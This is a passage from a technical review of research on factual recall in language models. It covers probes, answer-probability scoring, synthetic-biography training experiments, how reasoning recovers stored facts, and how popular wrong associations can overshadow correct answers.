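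| No examples: own choice | 59.0 | 80.6 | 38.8 | 51.2 |
| No examples: own choice with PriDe | 62.4 | 84.7 | 63.0 | 58.3 |
| No examples: best head | 63.4 | 84.0 | 63.4 | 57.0 |
| Five examples: own choice | 63.7 | 86.1 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| Five examples: best head | 62.0 | 85.4 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

On HellaSwag, the head scores 24.6 points higher than the model, and PriDe recovers 24.2 of those points. With five examples, the model's own choice scores higher than the head on MMLU and CosmosQA. The head keeps a clear lead only on HaluDialogue, where it is 5.7 points ahead.

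PriDe is less reliable in older models. It lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU from 26.7% to 15.5% when the prompt contained no examples, while the best head scored 33.6%. With five examples in the prompt, the model's own accuracy rose to 43.8%, slightly above the head's 42.7%.

Setting the outputs of the good heads to zero reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy almost to chance, which suggests that the model needs them to choose an answer. In two models with further training, however, removing the same number of randomly chosen heads sometimes reduced accuracy about as much.

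### One answer, several wordings

In free generation, synonyms split the probability of a single idea, as *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes with "computer" and "PC". A wrong answer with only one common wording can then be the most probable string even though the right idea is more probable overall.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measure this competition for a question *x* and a list of answers *L*. If *G*ₗ is the set of all wordings of answer *ℓ*, including *ℓ* itself, the competition is

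$$\mathrm{SFC}(L,x) = \sum_{\ell \in L} \big(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\big)$$

If the total probability of all strings outside the answer list is smaller than the top answer's lead over the second, adding the missing synonyms cannot change which answer ranks first.

The Volvo example meets this condition. "BMW" has a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" has 0.012, a lead of 0.749. The six listed candidates total about 0.774, leaving 0.226 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other names for Volvo, "BMW" would still be more probable, so its higher ranking is not a side effect of wording.

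Where wording matters, a better external score may help. Holtzman and colleagues adjust each option's probability for how likely the model finds it in that kind of task without the particular question. This improved accuracy in all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested. Gekhman and colleagues did not try such a correction, which would count as an external score. It might reduce the advantage of names that are common regardless of the question.

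Length normalisation removes the penalty on long names, but it can also favour a wrong one, as it did with "BMW Group", because the later tokens of a long name are often nearly certain once the first has appeared. If the first of five tokens has a probability of 0.02 and the others are close to 1, the normalised score is 0.02^(1/5), or 0.46. That is higher than the score of a one-token name with a probability of 0.3, which the model would produce 15 times as often.

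P(True) and the probe each give the complete answer a single score instead of multiplying probabilities over its tokens. Part of their advantage over answer probability on long names may therefore come from avoiding the length problem rather than from better access to the fact.

### What exact matching does to the gap

In *Inside-Out*, exact matching missed most of the correct answers to questions about spouses. 669 answers matched the gold answer exactly, and the grading model accepted another 2,887. The researchers checked 135 of these additional answers and agreed with the model on 129. They therefore estimated a total of about 3,426 correct answers, of which exact matching found 19.5%. Exact matching was still 99.1% accurate overall, because about 311,000 other answers were wrong and almost any grader would reject them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a grader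 recognizes correct answers.

The 19.5% probably exaggerates how often exact matching would reject an ordinary reply. The three models generated more than a million samples for these questions, but the total here is only about 315,000, which suggests that each distinct wording counts once. Suppose a model writes the gold answer 990 times and ten longer versions once each. Exact matching would accept only one of the 11 wordings (9%) but 99% of the replies. A few questions had very many correct wordings because the model added remarks such as "This answer relates to the Greek mythology context." Removing these long answers did not affect the study's findings.

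Even so, strict grading can distort K. In the Volvo example, exact matching would count "Volvo" as wrong, leaving "Volvo Buses" as the only correct answer to compare with the other five.

| K for the Volvo B58 | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Volvo" counts as correct | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| "Volvo" counts as wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The probe's lead over answer probability grows from 0.625 to 1, because the model almost never produces the only right wording left. Its lead over P(True) shrinks from 0.375 to 0.2. Poor grading can therefore make the gap look larger or smaller, depending on which external score the probe is compared with.

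### Differences that survive fair grading

Calderon and colleagues gave answers at the wrong level of detail a separate label, "partially", and tested three ways of handling them in WikiProfile. The strictest drops a fact if any of its questions has no answer that is clearly right or wrong. The rule they adopted drops it only if this happens to both questions of a pair, such as the two encoding questions. The most lenient also treats partly correct answers as correct. The table shows the percentage of facts that are encoded but not directly recalled under each rule:

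| Model | Strictest | Adopted | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.1 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1 | 40.2 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5 | 32.5 | 37.2 |

The choice of rule changes the frontier models' results by about two points at most, so disputes over detail cannot explain why these models complete a passage but fail to answer questions about the same fact. The choice matters more for Gemma 3 4B, which shows the largest gap under the most lenient rule.

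The difference between judging and generating also remains after a correction for guessing, but it is smaller. GPT 5.4 judged the basketball scores with an average accuracy of 84%, 34 points above its accuracy in generating them, but a model can judge half the cases correctly by chance. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it either knows a score or guesses, it knows 68% of them (0.80 + 0.88 − 1). The difference is then 18 points, give or take about 10.

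Some of those 18 points may reflect partial knowledge, since a model that has learned only that a game was close can still reject a lopsided score. In a test on weekly music charts, Davidson and colleagues found that models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. The measured advantage of judging therefore depends on how hard the wrong answers are to rule out.

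Answer format explains less of the probe's lead over P(True) than of any other difference. Both methods score the same candidates with the same correctness labels, and random guessing would give either one a K of about one half. Neither has to produce the answer or choose its wording. The gap between them is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than any comparison between a probe and a generated answer.

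## Why can a fact be stored and still not come out?

A proposed answer helps a model recall a fact by acting as a cue, and the text that originally surrounded the fact can do the same. Calderon and colleagues argue that recall gets worse as questions differ more from the conditions in which the model learned the fact. Their evidence is indirect, because they couldn't inspect the training text of the frontier models they tested. Training a small model from scratch on invented facts gives a more direct test, because the researchers decide how every fact appears.

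### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and a short biography states these in six sentences, in that order. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The experiment had three steps:

1. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, until it predicted the start of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time.
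2. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learned what a question like "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" requires.
3. They asked it the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had seen but about whom it had never seen a question.

They then varied how many biographies each person had.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
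|---|---|
| One, sentences in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% depends a lot on position. In the fixed order, the birth date always comes right after the name, and the model got 33% of birth dates right. Those correct birth dates make up more than half of its total score over the six attributes.

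Training ran for the same number of steps each time, so each person appeared about 540 times whether the text contained one biography of them or five. The difference between 9.7% and 96.6% therefore comes from variety, not the number of exposures. A 682-million-parameter model trained for 1,350 passes over the single biographies also failed under every fine-tuning setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

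Rarity alone may not explain why a model fails to produce a fact it has stored. Facts that are rare in real text usually also appear in few wordings, and page views or counts of joint mentions can't be used to separate the two effects. A bassist whose name appears on a hundred websites that all copy one Wikipedia sentence might be harder to recall than one whom five journalists have each described in their own words.

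### What a probe finds on the person's name

To see where the model had attached each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li ran a biography through it and trained a nearly linear probe to predict the employer from the hidden state at several points in the text. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, close to the rate from guessing the most common employer, until the word just before the employer, where it was right almost every time. When the model had been trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe was right almost every time from the first position they tested, where the model had seen the person's name but none of the attributes.

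The model trained on one biography per person had apparently learned to predict an employer, such as Meta, from the combination of name, birthday, university and major that came before it. A question supplies only the name, which isn't enough. In another version of the data, the university always came before the major, while the rest of the order varied. The probe found the major much more reliably once the university had appeared, which suggests that the model had partly attached the major to the university instead of the person.

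A second probe received only the person's name. Across all versions of the training text, its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the fine-tuned model answered correctly. When the model could not answer, the fact usually could not be recovered with this probe either.

The model could reproduce the biography almost perfectly, so it had encoded the employer by Calderon and colleagues' definition. But the probe on the name failed along with the answer, so there was no gap between the internal score and the generated answer. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. This could be one reason why Jiang and colleagues found that the right answer usually didn't rank first at any intermediate layer, even for facts the model had stated under another wording.

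The probe in *Inside-Out* also receives a proposed answer, and placing "Meta Platforms" next to the name might be enough to make a weak link between them detectable. But it would not restore the missing sentences about the birthday and the university, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this kind of probe.

### Why real models do better than this

Real training text differs from the single biographies in ways that help a model recall facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. It seemed to learn the facts from the questions first and then connect the biographies to them, which they compare to studying to pass a test.

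Training a model on several biographies of some people also helps it answer questions about people with only one. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each and asked questions about people who still had only one. Accuracy for these people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed and the fine-tuning included no questions about them. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Training on the celebrities seems to teach the model to attach facts to names, which it then does for everyone else too. Adding Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, and the benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats.

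Frontier models' training data covers many celebrities, so these models should rarely fail as completely as a model trained on only one biography per person. That fits Gemini-3-Pro's recall of 63% of the rare facts it has encoded. The celebrity result also suggests that rare facts should be hardest to recall when their wording or type has no counterpart among famous subjects, although nobody seems to have tested this in a large model.

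Results from small models trained on biographies of invented people may not hold for commercial systems. However, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses an adapted version of these biographies, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts in much the same way as large language models.

### Signal and interference

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a different account, in which the frequency of a fact and the size of the model do matter directly. It starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts must overlap. If *vᵢ* is the direction for concept *i*, retrieving the concept gives

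$$r_i = \langle v_i, v_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from everything else in the model. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a model with four times as many usable dimensions has roughly half the interference. A concept's signal grows with its frequency in training, and the model recalls the concept when that signal is stronger than the interference. A rare fact can therefore leave a trace in the weights that is too weak to produce an answer.

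To test this, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They used the number of works on a topic in the OpenAlex catalogue as a stand-in for its frequency in training text. Climate change has about 1.2 million works and the prevention of school dropout in rural areas has 32. Software checked each reference against scholarly databases, a language model judged its relevance, and the two scores multiplied together gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

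$$\text{quality} = \sigma\big(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19\big)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Model size explains 42% of the variation in quality and topic frequency another 18%. The coefficients imply that a topic with a tenth of the literature needs about twice as many parameters for the same quality. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

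The errors also seem to come from noise. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters gave fully correct references 72% of the time and references the software could not verify 13% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 30% and 42%. Many of the remaining references were real papers with a wrong year, venue or co-author, so recall had degraded but not disappeared.

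The effect of topic frequency is harder to interpret, because the models could choose which works to cite. On climate change, a model can name the ten most famous papers out of more than a million, while on rural school dropout it has to name almost a third of all the catalogued works on the topic. Some of the difference in quality would therefore remain even if every paper were equally easy to recall. Citation counts avoid part of this problem. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one, so larger models recall less prominent works.

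Smith and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so a missing paper may be absent from the weights or stored too weakly for the model to produce it. Their two variables also can't explain the biography results, where models of the same size saw each person equally often but scored either 9.7% or 96.6%. Explaining recall requires a third variable for how well the question matches the cues the model learned the fact from. The interference account could include this variable if a poorly matched question produced a weaker signal, but Smith and colleagues do not model this.

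### How much thinking recovers

If a question supplies too few cues, a model might generate the missing ones itself. The model trained on single biographies could probably recite Anya Briar Forger's biography from her name and then find her employer in it, but Allen-Zhu and Li had it answer immediately. Thinking gives a model the chance to generate such cues before answering, so an answer that appears only with thinking suggests that the model had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it directly.

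Calderon and colleagues measured how much thinking improves a model's recall of encoded facts. The last column divides that gain by the share of facts the model failed to recall directly.

| Encoded facts | Direct recall | Gain from thinking | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, Gemini-3-Pro | 63.3% | 20.1 points | 55% |
| Popular, Gemini-3-Pro | 84.6% | 11.3 points | 73% |
| Reverse questions, GPT-5 | 74% | 19 points | 73% |
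| Direct questions, GPT-5 | 82.9% | 12 points | 70% |

They conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. This is true in percentage points, but weak recall also leaves more failures to fix. Thinking fixes about the same share of failures on reverse and direct questions, and a smaller share on rare facts than on popular ones. It reduces the difference in failure rates between rare and popular facts from 21 percentage points to 12.5. But with thinking, Gemini-3-Pro still fails on 16.6% of the rare facts and 4.1% of the popular ones, so rare facts are about four times as likely to fail, up from 2.4 times without thinking.

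Some of the remaining failures may involve facts that the model stored especially weakly. Others may involve facts that it got right in the encoding test only by guessing.

### Encoded facts recover more often

Thinking should help much more with stored facts than with missing ones if it works by improving recall. Calderon and colleagues report that models trained to think recover 40% to 65% of the facts they have encoded but cannot recall directly. For facts they have not encoded, they give the range as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The results for individual models support the wider range:

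| Model | Recovered, encoded facts | Recovered, unencoded facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 42% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 2% |

The right-hand column is imprecise for the best models because they have so few unencoded facts. Gemini-3-Pro has about 40, of which thinking recovered about six. Both columns count only gains, leaving out the few facts that models can recall without thinking but lose with it.

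Thinking could also help just by making answers more varied. That would make at least one of eight attempts more likely to be right, but it would not make a model right seven times out of eight. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking improved both measures in models trained for it, which rules out variety as the main cause in those models. The three larger Gemma models, which thought only because they were prompted to, were right at least once more often but consistently right less often, so much of their benefit may come from variety. The high recovery rates of frontier models may therefore not apply to the small open models, which have the best evidence of hidden knowledge.

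### Meaningless text and recalled facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions, which need no working out. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and two sets of 1,000 questions. One set came from SimpleQA-Verified, a collection of hard factual questions, and the other from the four EntityQuestions relations used in *Inside-Out*.

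The first experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and the model then answered. The first two rows of the table show that this meaningless text raised accuracy considerably. The last three rows come from a separate analysis that leaves out 25 of the SimpleQA questions and 39 of the others.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
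|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless text | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only reasoning whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Each additional token lets the network process the question again before it answers. To check whether reasoning mode alone explained the improvement, the researchers also tried the sentence just once. Repeating it gave consistently better results, so the extra computation does help, but on SimpleQA-Verified results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

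Meaningless text provides about three quarters of the benefit of reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified, and more on EntityQuestions, when performance is measured by single answers. Gekhman and colleagues put more weight on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, for *k* up to 100. Meaningless text of any length fell short of real reasoning on that measure, so they examined what the reasoning contained.

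Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had stated while reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the model this list and had it answer with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning and did considerably better than filler text of the same length. When they inserted the list in place of the model's reasoning, it matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions. They call this effect factual priming, because recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall.

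One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings, and when given only the first nine names from that list, it correctly answered Birendra. When filler text replaced the list, it named the seventh king. The model has probably seen the tenth name alongside the other nine, so providing those nine makes the question much like a completion task. They also rule out nine wrong answers, which would help if the model was guessing among Nepalese kings.

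False facts may do harm in the same way. On EntityQuestions, the model's final answer was right for 71.1% of the reasoning traces whose facts were all correct and 32.2% of those with at least one error. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which inflates the difference. The table above is less affected by this problem because it averages over questions. There, excluding traces with errors from those that state facts raises accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces with and without errors within each question and found that errors went with lower accuracy. They inferred this from a fitted line with a slope below 1, which noise in the success rates could partly produce.

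### A larger gain on SimpleQA?

*Thinking to Recall* reports that reasoning helps more on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions, and attributes this to facts that are harder to retrieve. The measure behind this claim is a weighted average of relative gains:

$$\Omega(N) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k}$$

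With *N* = 100, three quarters of the weight falls on values of *k* above 50, so Ω mostly describes what a model can produce in many attempts. Ω also divides by accuracy without reasoning, which is lower on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions. For single answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning raises accuracy by about 35% on SimpleQA-Verified and 25% on EntityQuestions in relative terms, but by 7 and 11 percentage points respectively. The evidence that reasoning helps most with the least accessible facts therefore depends on the choice of measure.

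### Recall, inference or guessing?

A model that thinks before answering might produce an answer it never stored, by working it out from other facts or by guessing better. If it were working answers out, thinking should help most with questions that need several steps. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA-Verified, whose creators labelled some questions as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. They found that thinking helped no more with those questions than with the rest. But about 90% of the questions are simple, and the estimates for the others are uncertain enough that the study could have missed a moderately larger gain.

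Thinking recovered 17% of the facts that GPT-5 had not encoded, which gives a rough idea of how much inference and guessing contribute. If they succeeded equally often for encoded facts, they would explain 17 percentage points of the 64% recovery rate for those facts, and recall would explain the other 47, or nearly three quarters. The true share of recall could be lower, because a model that has stored one fact about a subject has probably stored related ones, which makes guessing easier. It could also be higher, because the encoding test may miss some stored facts.

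Some answers are also easier to guess than others. In one example from *Thinking to Recall*, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave 2019 as the year the scientist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With meaningless text in place of reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018. A model that had stored only that she entered recently could have switched to the correct year by luck. The names of spouses and authors are much harder to guess, so the ten-point gain from meaningless text on EntityQuestions is better evidence of recall.

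Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, show that it is hard to separate recall from good guessing. Suppressing reasoning in three open models lowered their scores on two sets of factual questions by 6.9 points on average. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason about trivia questions by rewarding correct answers. Its score on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its reasoning did not become noticeably richer. Often the model just stated the right answer earlier, and sometimes it seemed only to guess better. This fits the finding that meaningless text helps, since what helps a model produce a fact need not look like a search for it.

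The same training barely helped on SimpleQA, raising the score from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. Ma and Hewitt did not test which facts the model had encoded, but a model with only 20 billion parameters has probably never stored most of the facts SimpleQA covers.

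## Do popular but wrong associations crowd out correct answers?

Rarity alone doesn't explain why models get facts about famous subjects wrong. A rival explanation is that a model gives a wrong answer when that answer is more strongly associated with the question than the right one, even if the right association is also strong.

Suppose a model's training text mentions one country with its capital 1,000 times and with its largest city 5,000 times. It mentions another country with its capital 50 times and with no other city more than 10 times. The model should do worse on the second country's capital if rarity causes failures, but worse on the first country's capital if failures come from wrong answers that appear with the country more often than the correct one.

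Ruscio and Thompson express this competition as a margin:

$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

Here *z* is the raw score of an answer's first token, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The rival is the highest-scoring alternative. The model selects the right token only if the margin *M* is positive. A negative margin can come from an unusually low score for the right answer or an unusually high score for the rival, and the wrong output alone doesn't show which.

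Their experiments on PopQA suggest that failures come more often from weak support for the right answer than from a strong wrong one. When they raised the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers, it became the top choice in more than half of the failures in most of these small models. In most of the remaining failures, the original rival stayed ahead. PopQA consists mostly of obscure subjects, so strong rivals could account for a larger share of failures on famous ones.

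### How popular are the wrong answers?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for signs of such rivals in six models' wrong answers. They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song, and in which city a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They measured how strongly an answer is tied to the question by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the film, song or player.

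About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the dataset, named an entity more popular than the right one. Between 20% and 40% named one that appeared more often with the subject of the question. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Results for the five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, look different on the second measure:

| Question | Accuracy | Wrong answer is more popular | Wrong answer co-occurs more often |
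|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21.0–71.5% | 47.8–64.2% | 4.5–10.1% |
| Performer of a song | 11.7–36.4% | 43.7–59.6% | 9.1–15.9% |
| Birthplace of a player | 4.2–13.4% | 68.7–79.4% | 33.2–47.3% |

The last two columns count only wrong answers. For films and songs, the right answer co-occurred with the subject at least as often as the wrong one in 84% or more of the open models' errors. The median wrong answer appeared with the film or song in one article or none. Judging by Wikipedia, most of these errors don't seem to be caused by a strong rival answer. The counts may miss some rivals, because Ni and colleagues entered zero when they couldn't find a value.

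### How often would a random wrong answer do the same?

Ni and colleagues give no baseline for these percentages, and the appropriate baseline differs between the two measures. A director picked at random from the dataset would be more popular than the correct one about half the time, or slightly more often if models tend to fail on less popular answers, as ChatGPT did. The 44% to 64% for films and songs is therefore close to what random errors would produce. The wrong directors ChatGPT named were less popular than the correct ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21.

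The figures for birthplaces are well above half, but sensible guessing could explain them. A model that knew nothing about the players and always answered "New York City" would nearly always name a more popular city than the right one, even though it had no right answer to crowd out. ChatGPT's errors fit this pattern, since only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong directors and 82% of its wrong performers.

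Co-occurrence is better evidence for films and songs than for birthplaces, even though the percentages are lower. A randomly chosen director would hardly ever appear in more articles with a film than its real director does, so even 5% to 10% is more than chance. A film's producer or star could easily appear in more, and Ni and colleagues suggest that models sometimes name the producer instead. The chance rate is higher for birthplaces, because the right city typically shares only one article with the player, and a large city where the player's team is based may share more.

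The models were also more confident in wrong answers that co-occurred more with the subject. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and controlled for the popularity of the subject and the answer. For ChatGPT's errors, the correlation between confidence and co-occurrence was 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs. In the open models, it was 0.18 to 0.27 on films and 0.14 to 0.46 on songs. It was close to zero for birthplaces. An association that raises the probability of a wrong answer makes it harder for the right one to rank above it, which lowers K under answer probability. But Ni and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish that popularity causes the errors.

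Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions for a test called ScientistQA. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Random guessing between the two would be wrong half the time. The researchers tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in eight configurations. When the models saw only the candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

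The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions but in only 44.6% to 57.1% of the errors. The models' error rates were therefore 16% to 49% lower on these questions than on the others. This is evidence against a general pull towards famous names, though the test's design may partly explain the result. The facts that rule out famous people are usually better known. For example, ruling out Einstein because the person described did not formulate special relativity requires knowing that Einstein did.

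### Changing only the wrong options

Researchers can also keep the question fixed and vary the popularity of its wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each question and measured their popularity by Wikipedia page views. They then built several multiple-choice versions of each question, with three of these wrong answers in each version. The table shows percent accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts. The last two rows are commercial models from 2025.

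| Model | Random wrong options | All three more popular than the right answer | One very popular, two of medium popularity | All three less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | – | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | – | 64.6 |

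The small models did no worse when all three wrong options were very popular, and Gemma improved. Abdallah and colleagues suggest this may be because a world-famous name unrelated to the question is easy to eliminate. A single very popular option next to two less popular ones lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The two commercial models lost 6 and 7 points when all the wrong options were popular. Each percentage is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the smaller differences could be noise, but the larger ones suggest that popularity has a modest effect of its own.

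Popular but wrong associations crowd out correct answers much less than the headline figures from Abdallah and colleagues suggest. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite with three popular wrong options, they report a correlation of −0.89 between being correct and the popularity of the chosen option. But every wrong option in that version is more popular than the right one, so the model picks a more popular answer whenever it is wrong. The model was wrong on 69% of the questions whether the wrong options were popular or random.

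They also gave five small models the questions without options and kept the ones each model answered correctly. With three popular wrong options added, accuracy on these questions was only 52%. The models evidently had some access to the right answers, but the study doesn't report their accuracy on the same questions with unpopular options. Some of the errors may come from the multiple-choice format, which can cause mistakes whatever the options are.

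### Overshadowing in models trained on true statements

The hypothesis concerns a strong link between a wrong answer and the particular question, and the answer's general fame is a poor measure of that link. Researchers can set the link's strength by training a model on artificial text. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study overshadowing, in which a frequent association displaces a rarer, correct one during generation.

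Their training text consisted of statements made from random tokens. They illustrate the structure with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", which share a beginning but differ in one word that determines the ending. The experiment worked as follows:

1. A set of *m* statements combined the same shared tokens with various distinguishing tokens, and all of them ended in answer A.
2. A smaller set of *n* statements used the same shared tokens with other distinguishing tokens and ended in answer B.
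3. After training, the researchers prompted the model with the beginning of a B statement and measured how often it produced A.

They divided this error rate by the rate at which the model correctly produced A for the A statements:

$$R = \frac{p(A \mid \text{shared tokens}, x_B)}{p(A \mid \text{shared tokens}, x_A)}$$

where *x* stands for the distinguishing tokens. If a model completed "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time, *R* would be 0.5.

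The error rate rose with the logarithm of relative popularity, *P* = *m*/*n*, which they varied from 2 to 100:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

The constants α and *P_c* come from fitting the data. Each doubling of the rival's relative frequency adds the same amount to *R*, although this can't continue indefinitely because the error rate can't exceed 100%.

In the training sets that Zhang and colleagues describe, answer B appears in one statement while the number of statements giving answer A grows. The error rate rises even though answer B stays equally rare, so its rarity can't explain the increase. This is direct evidence that relative frequency matters. They also argue that overshadowing affects facts that are not rare. That is a natural extension, but testing it would require comparing, say, 100 statements of a fact with 1,000 of its rival.

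Two other quantities followed the same logarithmic pattern. One is relative length, the total number of tokens in the prompt's shared and distinguishing parts divided by the number in the distinguishing part. When asked who is a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered Kim Jong Un. Only the word "singer" in that question separates the right kind of answer from politicians. The other quantity is model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more and so merge rare patterns into common ones. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that errors repeated in every sample don't become rarer as models grow, even though larger models recall more facts overall.

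The curves fitted to random tokens also predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8%. In one of those tasks, five invented events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the model tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. The Istanbul event has no link to Dubai, but the model has learned that "Dubai" is the usual answer to this type of question, much as a model might give a large city as an unknown player's birthplace. The Volvo B58 confusion is different because "B58" itself is associated with BMW.

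### Did the model ever learn the losing fact?

A frequent rival could stop a model from learning a fact in the first place, instead of displacing it during generation. Zhang and colleagues' error rate doesn't separate these possibilities, since the model produces answer A either way. Their method for correcting the errors provides some evidence. It masks the distinguishing tokens, measures the probability of each possible next token without them, and looks for answers that the distinguishing tokens made more likely:

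$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{masked prompt})$$

For "Happy Groundhog", "Year" may be the most probable continuation with or without "Groundhog", but including "Groundhog" makes "Day" much more probable. The subtraction then favours "Day".

On the random-token statements, this raised the share of correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral 7B. So for at least a quarter of the prompts, the model had learned something about the right answer but still produced a wrong one. But the method uses only output probabilities, so the answers it recovers don't count as hidden knowledge. About half of the answers were still wrong, and the models may never have learned those facts.

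### When two clues point to different people

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) examines competition between clues within a single question. In one example, the model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was on the label Warner Bros. Records but had no association with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, possibly because the label is more strongly linked to him in the training text, although both men were on it.

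They call an association that a prompt can activate a key. If *k_r* is the key that leads to the right answer, *k_w* the one that leads to the wrong answer, and *x* the content of the question, their model of the competition is

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \propto \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

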